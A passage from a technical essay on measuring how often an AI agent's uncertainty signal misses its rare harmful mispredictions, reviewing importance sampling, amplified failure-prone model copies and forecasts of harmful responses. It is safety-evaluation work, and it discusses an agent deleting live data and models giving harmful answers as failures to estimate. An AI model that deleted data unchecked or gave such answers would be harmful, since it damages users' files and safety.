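m = Σ p(c) × P(miss | c).

Here c is a task, p(c) is its share of real use, and P(miss | c) is the share of the agent's runs on that task that end in a miss. Suppose the file-deleting agent behaves like this:

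| Kind of task | Share of real use | Runs with a miss | Runs with a catch | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directory with a disguised link to live data | 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| Any other task | 9,999 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9 in 100,000 | 10% |

Over all tasks, the agent makes 19 harmful mispredictions in 100,000 runs, and its uncertainty signal misses 9 of them, a miss rate of 47%. A tester who turned off the model's randomness and ran each task once would see only the failures in the first row and report a miss rate of 89%. Someone who repeated ordinary tasks thousands of times would report 10%.

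A difference like this is plausible if the uncertainty signal measures disagreement among repeated answers. The signal will rise when the agent makes a mistake by chance, because most of its other answers will differ, but it will stay low when the agent misreads a disguised link every time and its answers agree on the wrong prediction. The tester also has to evaluate the signal on every run, because the signal can miss a mistake in one run of a task and catch one in the next.

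### Searching for rare inputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) had the model always return its most probable next token, so an output could be rare only because the inputs that produced it were rare. They drew random inputs, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code, and estimated how often the model would return a chosen token. Their three models were small, with one, two and four layers.

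The reference probabilities came from running 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and each of eight input distributions. The 256 target tokens had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and each estimation method got only 65,536 model calls. The reference probabilities are rough for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion would come up about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a relative error of about 50%.

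One of their importance sampling methods uses the model's gradients to estimate how much each input token raises the target's score. It then draws the helpful tokens more often:

q_i(x) ∝ p_i(x) × exp(s_i(x)/T),

where p_i(x) is the usual probability of token x at position i, s_i(x) is its average effect on the score, and T controls how strongly the proposal favours helpful tokens. With T set to 1, a token that raises the score by 3 gets about 20 times its usual share relative to a token with no effect.

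This method treats every position separately, so it can't account for failures that need two particular tokens together. The other method uses a Markov chain that changes one token at a time and scores the whole input. It did better on the larger models, while the first method did better on the smaller ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. An agent's misses may also depend on combinations, such as a harmless-looking name together with a link to live data.

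### Estimating without finding an input

Both methods have to find inputs that trigger the event, which may be impossible even when the probability is easy to work out. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that returns a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a given hash, but treating the output as random gives the probability of that hash.

They therefore also tried *activation extrapolation*, which uses the model's activations, the numbers inside it just before it outputs a token. Their main version splits each sampled set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose the model outputs the target token only when both parts have an unusual value, and each value occurs once in 10,000 samples. The original sample will probably contain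 six or seven of each value and no case with both, but the recombined set will contain about 43 such cases. The resulting estimate of 1 in 100 million is correct if the parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, and the estimate is then wrong.

Importance sampling gave better estimates overall than activation extrapolation, although both beat random testing. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because it doesn't need an example of the failure.

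*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies splitting to the activations instead. It fits a distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce, then moves in stages from typical activations towards ones that would produce the target token. This avoids the assumption that the two parts are independent, but the estimate depends on the fitted distribution. If real activations reach the target region more often than that distribution implies, more samples won't correct the error.

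The ranking of the methods depended on how the comparison penalised errors. Wu and Hilton penalised an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. To handle the zeros, they adjusted each method's estimates using the known true values, which a tester wouldn't have in practice. The 2026 paper introduces a penalty that stays finite at zero and lets the tester choose how much worse an underestimate is. When errors in both directions were penalised about equally, splitting beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer one. Recombination could do better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate.

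These methods suit events that the next token determines. They would need much more work before they could measure harm from an agent's actions, because nobody can run a set of activations in a sandbox, as they could a task, to see whether the agent deletes live data.

### Templates and generated prompts

A tester who writes tasks from a template knows the probability of every version. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* used school maths problems with blanks for names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. The model answered a version several times and failed if the majority answer was wrong.

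The failures clustered on particular values. In a problem about coloured golf balls, about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The cross-entropy method learned how often to draw each value for each blank, and the final proposal gave the ordinary distribution a weight of 10% to 50%. For the deleting agent, the blanks could be the directory's name, age and number of links.

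The 156-fold saving came from one problem and one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Across the 17 model-problem pairs with results at the largest number of votes, the median saving was about 4.6-fold when 10% of draws came from the ordinary distribution. On Gemini's best problem, reducing the number of votes from 16 to 4 cut the saving from 156-fold to 1.06-fold.

Voting explains much of this. It removes errors that occur by chance and leaves those that a model makes consistently, so the remaining failures come mostly from rare inputs and are easier to target. An agent that deletes a directory acts on a single answer, without voting. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work less well on single answers, so testers can probably expect savings nearer the low end for such agents.

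Templates cover only the situations that someone thought to write down. RareTrap, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), generates prompts from random numbers:

1. Draw a short list of numbers from a normal distribution.
2. Use a fixed formula to turn the list into points in the space where a separate open model, the surrogate, represents its tokens.
3. Replace each point with the nearest token and join the tokens into a prompt.
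4. Send the prompt to the model under test and score the response.

Subset simulation then makes small changes to the numbers and keeps those that meet the current level of severity. The tester needs only the responses, so the method also works on models available only through an online service. The paper tested ten open models for very long and very repetitive responses, and tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for very long ones.

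The paper reports estimates from as few as 200 evaluations, but the number needed depends heavily on how rare the event is. With batches of 100 and the worst tenth kept each time, 200 evaluations cover two batches, which is enough for an event with a probability of about 1 in 100. A rarer event needs more batches, which means either running more evaluations or using smaller batches that give noisier estimates.

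The estimates also varied substantially with the surrogate, because each surrogate generates a different mixture of prompts. The paper presents its probabilities as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment. Deployment simulation uses more realistic conversations but, according to the paper, loses precision when events are very rare. Length and repetition also increase gradually, which suits splitting.

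### Forecasting the worst cases from a smaller sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated from a small test to a much larger deployment. They start with each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query can have a measurable elicitation probability even if the first few responses to it are harmless. The forecast works as follows:

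1. Estimate the elicitation probability P of every query in the test set.
2. Convert each one to the score −log(−log P), which rises as P rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of how rare it is. In a test set of 1,000, the highest score counts as a 1-in-1,000 event.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample grow as the sample gets bigger. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, to 2.25 and then 1.69. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then produce the behaviour about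 once in 180 responses, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 50.

Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their test sizes, the method underestimated the worst case 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

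They also forecast the chance of at least one failure in a whole deployment, 1 − Π(1 − P_i), where P_i is the elicitation probability of the ith query. This accounts for both rare inputs and rare outputs. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure.

In most of the experiments, the behaviour was one fixed sentence or keyword, whose probability the model gives directly. A smaller experiment sampled 100 or 500 responses per query, and its worst-case forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. All the forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries.

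An error of a factor of ten can be acceptable for m when the tester only needs to know whether to expect one miss a year or a thousand. The same error makes a miss rate useless, because the tester couldn't tell 8% from 80%. Calculating the miss rate by dividing separate forecasts of m and e could make the error even larger.

### A failure-prone model as the proposal

Checking only one answer per request can miss many requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

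Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran about 90 safety prompts many times each and found that models with similar scores when each prompt was answered three times could have quite different failure rates. Broadwater also points out that uncertainty estimates alone don't show how often failures happen. But repeating a prompt is plain Monte Carlo, so estimating the rate of rare failures still takes many samples.

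The tester can instead draw answers from a modified copy of the model that fails more often, as in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE)*, and weight each one. Both models give a probability for every token based on the text before it, so the weight of an answer y to a task c is a product over its tokens:

w(y | c) = Π p(y_t | c, earlier tokens) / q(y_t | c, earlier tokens).

Here p is the original model and q is the failure-prone copy. Suppose three choices matter in a run of the deleting agent, and the two models agree on everything else:

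| What the agent writes | Probability, original | Probability, failure-prone copy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan that skips checking for links | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| A prediction that the deletion is safe | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| The command to delete the whole directory | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

The ratios multiply to 0.015, so if this run ends in a miss, it counts as 0.015 of a miss. The third ratio is above 1 because the copy was less likely than the original to write that command. In a real run, every token contributes a ratio, so the weights can become very uneven.

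The copy should therefore fail more often but otherwise write much like the original. Angell and colleagues changed the model's internal activations to make failures more common, and used the cross-entropy method to choose the strength of the change. They limited the difference between the two models by mixing their token probabilities, and by having the original finish an answer that the copy had begun, so that every token after the switch has a ratio of exactly 1. As with the gusts in the NASA study, mixing limits the ratio at each step but not the weight of a whole run.

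Their estimates matched those from repeated sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary answers would have a 95% chance of containing no failure. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts, and helped most when these behaviours were rare.

The check is weak for rare events because the reference values came from 10,000 ordinary answers, among which an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would turn up about once. Some of the estimates are also far too low for repeated sampling to confirm. For one request to a model called Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion, and rewording the request raised it to 1.5 in 1,000. If the estimates are roughly right, a tester can infer little about one wording from the result for another, and has to sample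 inputs as well as answers.

### Much rarer outputs

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, trained the failure-prone copy by adjusting the model's weights. The training rewards changes that make the event more likely and penalises departures from the original model, with a larger penalty when the importance weights become too uneven. The method needs a *surrogate*, in this case a score that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely, but it doesn't need examples of the event.

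To check probabilities as low as 1 in a billion, Yang and colleagues mostly chose events that allow a more precise calculation, such as a particular word appearing within 10 to 50 tokens. At each step of an ordinary run, the model assigns a probability to the chosen word coming next. Adding these probabilities until the word appears, or until the run ends if it never does, gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability. If the probability is 1 in 10 billion at each of 50 steps, the run's estimate is 5 in a billion. For the rarest events, this method gave reference values with errors of about 1%.

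They tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with 2.6 billion. For ten single-word events on GPT-2 with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, about 1,100 outputs of 50 tokens were enough to estimate the probability within a factor of ten 95% of the time. Plain Monte Carlo would have needed 92 million outputs. Even counting the training of the copy, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain Monte Carlo at every output length they tried.

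The advantage was smaller for more complicated events. The table shows results for three words that had to appear in a given order within ten tokens, with the same target of a factor of ten:

| Probability of the event | Saving in samples | Efficiency gain including training |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 in 1,000 | 12 times | 0.017 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 113 times | 0.42 times |
| 3 in 100,000 | 388 times | 1.4 times |
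| 5.8 in 1 million | 1,020 times | 7.6 times |
| 1.3 in 1 million | 2,090 times | 35 times |

For the most common event, training a copy took about 59 times the resources that random testing would have needed. Training saved resources overall only when the event was rarer than roughly 1 in 20,000.

These events also had unusually good surrogates, because the model directly gives the probability of the word that training should encourage. Data loss has no such probability, so Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary step as the surrogate, such as issuing a delete command, and accepting that many runs with that step will be harmless. This should work well for estimating a miss rate, because misses and catches both involve the command.

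An estimate that is only accurate to within a factor of ten is also too loose for a miss rate. The savings shrank as Yang and colleagues required more accuracy, and the strictest target in their averaged results was an estimate within a factor of about three.

### A miss rate for the file-deleting agent

The following design combines weighted tasks with weighted outputs:

1. **Define harm.** For example, a run counts as a harmful misprediction if the agent predicts that a deletion is safe and it removes any live file. Fix the flag threshold at the same time.
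2. **Choose the tasks.** Draw risky kinds of directory more often than they occur in real use, keep some ordinary tasks, and record each task's weight p(c)/q(c).
3. **Build a failure-prone copy.** Train or adjust it towards harmful mispredictions in general, so that it produces both misses and catches.
4. **Run the tasks in a sandbox.** Record the probability of every token under both models, including tokens in the agent's private reasoning. Carry out the deletion even if the agent would have raised a flag.
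5. **Run the uncertainty signal on each run** and record whether it passes the threshold.
6. **Compare the prediction with the result** and label the run a miss, a catch or neither.
7. **Form the ratio.** Multiply each run's task weight by its output weight, then divide the weighted misses by the weighted total of misses and catches.

In step 5, the signal must be the one that the original agent would have produced at that point. If the signal uses token probabilities, the tester should get them by feeding the copy's text to the original model. If it measures disagreement among repeated answers, the original model should write those extra answers, which then need no weights of their own. If the agent states its confidence in words, that statement is part of the run, so the output weight already covers it.

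The agent may also read files or receive error messages during the run. The probabilities of the sandbox's responses cancel out of the importance weight, as those of a simulator's responses do. Angell and colleagues give the same formula for conversations with a simulated user.

For the two kinds of task at the start of this section, the results might look like this:

| | Disguised link | Any other task |
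|---|---|---|
| Model used for the runs | Original agent | Failure-prone copy |
| Runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Task weight | 0.0002 | 2 |
| Misses | 800 | 100 |
| Average output weight of a miss | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Catches | 100 | 300 |
| Average output weight of a catch | 1 | 0.0003 |
| Weighted misses | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Weighted catches | 0.02 | 0.18 |

The estimated miss rate is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.20), or 47%, which is correct, while the raw rate is 900/1,300, or 69%. The original agent fails often enough on the tasks with disguised links that it can be used to run them. On the other tasks, the copy produced one miss for every three catches, and the output weights restore the true ratio of one to nine.

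If all misses of one kind had equal weights, and so did all catches, the standard error would be under 2 percentage points. Random testing would need more than 3 million runs to match that. Real output weights vary a lot, so the actual standard error would be larger.

### Which steps studies have tested

Researchers have tested several parts of this design separately:

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
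| Weighting unusual inputs | Wu and Hilton for single tokens, Kim and colleagues for maths templates |
| Weighting outputs from a failure-prone copy | Angell and colleagues for single answers, Yang and colleagues for up to 50 tokens |
| Multiplying input and output weights | Angell and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches but did not test it |
| Weighting runs with several turns | Angell and colleagues give a formula but did not test it |
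| Running an uncertainty signal on each weighted run | None of these studies |
| Dividing one weighted total by another | Marchant and Rubinstein for classifiers, and the driver-warning study |

No published study appears to have used this method to measure how often an agent's uncertainty flag misses harmful mispredictions. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes important data, but their experiments measured words and profanity in generated text.

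A tester could first try the procedure on a weaker agent that makes a harmful misprediction in one run out of 100. With 10,000 random runs, about 100 would be harmful mispredictions, enough to measure a miss rate near 50% with a standard error of 5 points. If the weighted estimate differed from this direct estimate by much more than their combined standard error, the tester would look for a mistake in the weights, the signal or the labels before moving on to an agent whose failures are too rare to check with random runs.

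## How a weighted estimate can be wrong and look precise

A weighted estimate and its standard error come from the same draws, so a kind of failure that never appears in the draws affects neither. Suppose an agent has two kinds of miss: deleting live data through a disguised link, and deleting a settings file that another program needs. Each happens in 5 of every 100,000 tasks, so the true frequency of misses, m, is 1 in 10,000. The tester's proposal distribution produces a link miss in half of all draws, but a settings-file miss in only 1 of every 10 million.

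The support condition holds, so the estimate is unbiased. Each link miss has a weight of 0.00005/0.5, or 0.0001. Each settings-file miss has a weight of 0.00005/0.0000001, or 500. A test with 10,000 draws will almost always have one of two results:

| | No settings-file miss in the draws | One settings-file miss in the draws |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this result | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Estimate of m | 0.00005 | 0.05 |
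| Reported standard error | 0.0000005 | 0.05 |

The average over many tests is correct, because 0.999 × 0.00005 + 0.001 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0001. But a tester who runs one test will almost certainly get half the true value, with a reported standard error of 1%. The real standard error is about 16 times the true value, more than 3,000 times the reported one. Repeating the test doesn't help much, since ten repetitions have a 99% chance of all giving the same wrong answer.

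The estimated miss rate can be further off. Suppose the two modes are kinds of harmful misprediction, again equally common, and the signal flags 90% of the link errors and 10% of the settings-file errors. The true miss rate is 50%. A test without any settings-file errors gives an estimate of 10%, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that a natural choice of proposal can have this problem. The theorem covers a normally distributed input that causes failure at either extreme, with a proposal centred on one of the two thresholds. In the earlier drone example, suppose updraughts stronger than 4 units also cause a crash. A proposal centred on a downdraught of 4 would produce such an updraught about 6 times in 10 quadrillion draws. With 10,000 draws, the estimate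 would be half the true probability, with a reported error of about 2%. If updraughts stronger than 3 units were enough to cause a crash, the estimate would be about 1/44 of the true probability, with the same reported error.

They found the same pattern in a two-variable simulation with two main failure regions. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one region and gave estimates about 50% too low, mostly with a reported error under 5%. A mixture of two normal distributions worked well. Splitting also gave estimates that were too low, by 30% to 40%.

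A weighted estimate can be wrong and look precise even when the proposal doesn't miss a whole mode. In the braking study by Innes and Ramamoorthy, the crude proposal gave an estimate about 10³³ times lower than the better proposal did, but its reported standard error over ten repetitions was only 18%. All ten repetitions had produced crashes of the same extremely unlikely kind.

### Why confident errors drop out of the draws

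Misses have a low uncertainty signal, so a proposal guided by that signal draws too few of them. An adaptive search worsens the imbalance with every round. Suppose link errors usually have a signal of 0.7 and settings-file errors a signal of 0.04. A cross-entropy search that keeps the cases with the highest signals will keep mostly link errors, refit the proposal to them, and draw even more of them in the next round. If each round multiplies the odds of drawing a link error rather than a settings-file error by 50, four rounds are enough to produce the imbalance in the example.

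Errors in the search are hard to correct because each round uses only cases drawn from the previous round's proposal. Yang and colleagues describe this problem for their failure-prone copies of language models. They distinguish the *precision* of a search score, the share of high-scoring cases that are real failures, from its *recall*, the share of real failures that score highly. Low precision wastes draws on harmless cases, which count as zero in the estimate, while low recall leaves some failures with very little probability under the proposal and therefore with huge weights.

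The uncertainty signal has very low recall for misses, while a broader score, such as whether the agent issued a delete command, has high recall. When Yang and colleagues set too small a penalty for departing from the original model, the copy of the model concentrated on a few easily found versions of the event, and the estimates were far too low. They acknowledge that no penalty can recover failures that the search score consistently fails to detect.

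### How weights spread out over a long run

Even a proposal that covers every mode can give unreliable estimates when runs are long, because the weight of a run is a product over its steps. Suppose that at every step the agent chooses between two equally likely options, and the proposal changes the odds from 50–50 to 61–39. The average squared weight per step is then 0.5²/0.61 + 0.5²/0.39, or about 1.05. If the steps are independent, the averages multiply:

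| Steps | Average squared weight of a run | Equally weighted runs that 10,000 runs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 9,500 |
| 50 | 11.5 | 870 |
| 100 | 131 | 76 |
| 200 | 17,300 | 0.6 |

This is called *weight degeneracy*. After 100 steps, a few runs carry most of the total weight, and after 200 steps one run can determine the result.

The table describes estimates that depend on every run, but only the weights of the misses affect the estimated frequency of misses. The ideal proposal for estimating that frequency gives every miss the same weight, however long the run is. Yang and colleagues therefore monitor the weights of all runs at first, then switch to the weights of the failures once at least a tenth of the runs are failures.

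### What the effective sample size measures

The last column of the table is an *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted cases that would carry about as much information as the weighted sample. Testers usually estimate it from the observed weights:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw².

For five cases with weights of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, the effective sample size is 10²/40, or 2.5. The case with a weight of 6 dominates, so the five are worth only two or three equally weighted cases. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) gives another version of effective sample size, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the weights and equal weights. It is less sensitive to the largest weight and gives 3.4 here.

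The effective sample size doesn't depend on which cases the signal missed. In the earlier example with routine and unusual tasks, the 510 harmful mispredictions have an effective sample size of 266, but the standard error of the miss rate was as large as it would be with 137 equally weighted ones, because the signal missed more of the heavily weighted cases. The delta-method standard error accounts for this, so it is a better guide to the precision of a miss rate than the effective sample size.

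The formula also can't detect a mode that the tester never sampled. In the settings-file example, the 5,000 link misses all have the same weight, so their effective sample size is 5,000, the best possible value. If one settings-file miss turned up, the effective sample size would fall to 1.002. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that accuracy requires many more draws than the true average squared weight. The observed average can be much lower, because the proposal rarely produces the cases with the largest weights. A high effective sample size is therefore only weak evidence that the estimate is sound, though a low one is good evidence of a problem.

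### How many draws are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, measured the necessary number of draws without using the variance. For a rare failure, let p_F be the reference distribution restricted to failures. The number of draws has to be roughly

N ≈ exp(D), where D is the average of log(p_F(x)/q(x)) over real failures.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that the cross-entropy method tries to minimise. The estimate is probably close to the true value if the number of draws is much larger than exp(D), and probably isn't if the number is much smaller. How much larger or smaller it must be depends on how much the log density ratio varies from one failure to another.

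For ordinary averages over all runs, the same result holds with p in place of p_F, and the number of runs needed can be much smaller than an estimate based on the variance. In the example with 100 steps, exp(D) is about 11, while the average squared weight is 131. The average squared weight is larger because it includes very rare runs with enormous weights, which don't occur in most tests. Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn against using the variance of the observed draws to decide when to stop.

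A tester shouldn't rely on exp(D) alone when there are several failure modes. In the settings-file example, the ratio p_F/q is 1 for a link miss and 5 million for a settings-file miss. The average logarithm is 7.7, so exp(D) is about 2,200. This suggests 10,000 draws are plenty, but they give the wrong answer 99.9% of the time. The theorem still holds, because its error bounds include the variation in the logarithm, which is very large here.

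Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, found that as failures become rarer, the estimate stays accurate relative to the true probability if and only if p_F(x)/q(x), divided by N, approaches zero for nearly all real failures. With 10,000 draws, this value is 500 for half of the failures in the example, so the condition fails. The tester would need many times 5 million draws to bring it close to zero.

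The tester can't check either condition directly, because both require averaging over real failures, including ones nobody has found. The conditions are more useful for comparing proposals when the failures are known, or for calculating how many draws a suspected mode would require.

### Checking the tail of the weights

The observed weights can reveal another problem, in which larger and larger weights keep appearing as the test continues. In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015), Vehtari and colleagues fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights. For 10,000 draws, the usual rule uses the largest 300 weights. The fitted value k̂ measures how slowly weights become rarer as they get larger. When k̂ is 0.5, weights twice as large are about four times as rare, and when it is 0.7, they are only about 2.7 times as rare.

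| k̂ | What it means for the estimate |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Very stable |
| 1/3 to 0.5 | The variance is finite, but the error of the ordinary estimate grows towards 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | Usable if the largest weights are smoothed |
| Above 0.7 | Unreliable, and more draws help too slowly to be practical |

When a normal proposal is narrower than a normal reference distribution with the same centre, the true k is one minus the ratio of the proposal's variance to the reference variance. The variance of the weights becomes infinite when k reaches 0.5.

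Vehtari and colleagues recommend calculating k̂ both for the weights alone and for the weights multiplied by the quantity of interest. For a miss rate, this means checking the weights of misses and of catches separately, since one group can have a much heavier tail than the other.

Unlike the effective sample size, k̂ can indicate a risk of weights larger than any observed so far, but only if those weights continue a pattern already visible in the draws. The 5,000 equal weights in the settings-file example have no tail, so nothing in them indicates that a weight of 500 is possible.

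### Clipping and smoothing large weights

The simplest way to control large weights is to *clip* them, replacing every weight above a limit with the limit. In the example with routine and unusual tasks, clipping the routine weight from 1.8 to 1 reduces the standard error of the miss rate from 3.1 points to 2.2. It also moves the estimate from the true 16.1% to 13.6%. The total error is slightly larger, but the confidence interval is narrower.

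Clipping reduces some weights and raises none, so it can only lower the expected estimate of m, which is the dangerous direction. It can move a miss rate either way, depending on whether misses or catches lose more weight. Clipping is safe only if the removed weight is a negligible part of the total, which a tester can't confirm for cases outside the sample.

*Pareto smoothing* is less drastic. It replaces each of the largest weights with the value that the fitted distribution predicts for its rank, capped at the largest original weight. According to *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018), this gives smaller mean squared errors than ordinary or clipped weights. It also introduces some bias and depends on the fitted distribution describing the tail well.

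Testers can avoid bias by smoothing weights only while they search for a proposal. Innes and Ramamoorthy raised each run's weight to the power 0.1 during the search, which reduced a 10²⁰-fold difference between two weights to a 100-fold difference. This kept unlikely runs from losing almost all influence on the search. The final estimate used exact weights on new runs, so it was unbiased. The smoothing doesn't guarantee that the search finds every mode.

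### Searching more widely

*Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) changes the cross-entropy method so that it is less likely to miss a mode. The first draws come from a heavy-tailed distribution, which reaches extreme cases more often than a normal distribution does. Later rounds gradually shift to a lighter-tailed mixture. The mixture starts with 20 components, and the method removes unnecessary ones, so the tester doesn't have to guess the number of modes.

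They tried this on a problem with three failure regions, one of which is easy to miss. Each method ran 50 times, and the table shows the results for the rarest failures they tried:

| Method | Error of the average estimate | Spread between repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, three components | 24% | 7% |
| Standard method, six components | 31% | 32% |
| Gao and Karniadakis | 8% | 15% |

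The standard method with three components was the most consistent, but its average estimate was three times as far from the true value as the new method's. It was consistent because it usually missed the same region. Doubling the number of components didn't fix this, because a component can't move to a region where the search has drawn no samples.

The evidence for the new method is experimental, and there is no proof that it finds every mode. It relies on the early, wide draws reaching each failure region and on a score that guides later rounds there. The heavy-tailed share shrinks almost to zero by the last round, so it doesn't limit the weights in the final estimate. A tester could add a defensive mixture at that stage.

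### Upper bounds that allow for unseen failures

Arief and colleagues avoid the missed-mode problem by estimating an upper bound on the failure probability. They assume that failures are *monotone*, meaning that if a case fails, every case at least as extreme in all its variables also fails. Each safe test therefore rules out failures in all cases that are milder in every variable. In the drone example, if a flight with a downdraught of 3 units and a load of 2 kilograms is safe, so is every flight with a weaker downdraught and a lighter load.

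The method has these steps:

1. Run a first set of tests, using any search method, and mark every block that a safe test rules out.
2. Train a neural network to separate failures from safe cases, then adjust its threshold until everything it calls safe lies inside the marked blocks.
3. Treat everything else as a possible failure, and find the most likely point in each part of that region.
4. Build a proposal with one component for each of those points, and estimate the probability of the whole region.

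The region in step 3 contains every real failure, so its probability can't be lower than the true failure probability. A poor neural network makes the bound looser but not invalid. In the two-variable simulation, Arief and colleagues started with the draws from the cross-entropy search that had missed a failure region, and still got a valid upper bound. In a test with random walks, their bounds were up to 2.5 times the true probability.

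Arief and colleagues also simulated a car following a human driver whose acceleration changed at random every four seconds. The single-normal cross-entropy method and splitting both gave stable crash probabilities. They think these were too low, because proposals with more components gave higher estimates. Random testing produced no crashes to check the estimates against, so the results of the simpler methods alone would not have revealed the problem.

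The guarantee requires monotone failures and a known, light-tailed input distribution. Misses by a software agent are unlikely to be monotone. More links in a directory may make a deletion more harmful, but they may also raise the uncertainty signal enough to catch the misprediction. Harmful mispredictions as a whole, whether caught or missed, are more likely to be monotone, but even they may not be, because an agent might check a very messy directory more carefully than a slightly messy one.

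Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived a bound that doesn't depend on the shape of the failure region. It applies to a defensive mixture, where W is the largest possible weight. With probability at least 1 − β, the true frequency is at most

m̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

where m̂ is the weighted estimate and V is the variance of the weighted results. The last term allows for failures with large weights that haven't appeared yet. The bound holds for any finite number of draws, provided that they are independent and the tester knows the exact probability of each case under both distributions.

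This bound remains valid when the proposal misses a mode, but it can be very loose. Suppose the tester in the settings-file example takes 10% of the 10,000 draws from the reference distribution, so W is 10. At 95% confidence, the last term alone is 0.0086, and the upper bound is about 87 times the true m. If the tester instead ran 10,000 random tests and saw one miss, the usual upper limit would be 0.00047. Reducing the last term to 0.0001 would take about 860,000 draws.

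The last term is at least about 8.6/N at this confidence level, while random testing with no failures gives an upper limit of about 3/N. The weighted bound is therefore better only when random testing would produce a fair number of failures. This was true in both experiments by Dietrich and colleagues, where about 1% of cases failed. In a test of a simulated quadrotor with a million draws, the weighted bound was 0.0138 and the random-testing bound was 0.0143, against a true value of about 0.0137.

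### Testing the method where the answer is known

A tester can also try the procedure on events whose true probability is known. Yang and colleagues score the estimates from such tests with the *quantile log error*. They repeat the estimate many times, calculate |log₁₀(estimate/true value)| each time, and take the 95th percentile. A score of 1 means that 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the true value. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error, so a method that often returns zero can't score well.

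They prefer this to the mean squared relative error, which depends heavily on rare overestimates. An estimate 100 times the true value has a squared relative error of 9,801, while an underestimate can have at most 1. In the settings-file example, the true mean squared relative error is about 250, but there is a 90% chance that 100 repetitions contain no overestimate, in which case the calculated value is 0.25.

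The quantile log error for that example is 0.30, because nearly every estimate is too low by a factor of two. Like other percentiles, it isn't affected by the rare cases where the estimate is 500 times too high. But it does show the consistent underestimate, because it measures how far the estimates are from the truth, not from one another. For a miss rate, which can't exceed 100%, the difference in percentage points is easier to interpret.

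The known events should be about as rare as the failures the tester wants to measure. Yang and colleagues tested a Markov-chain method by Dorman and colleagues on the same word events they had used for their own method. It was accurate for moderately common events, and would have looked reliable if they had tested only those, but it recorded no hits for events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

Known-answer tests support a method only for failures that are about as hard to find as the test events, and a confident misprediction is probably harder to find than a particular word. A tester can make the check harder by planting a failure, such as a type of settings file that the agent wrongly treats as disposable, and setting how often it appears in the reference distribution. If the people who design the search don't know about the planted failure, the test shows whether their estimate still includes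 it.

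## The reference distribution, the simulator and the judge of harm

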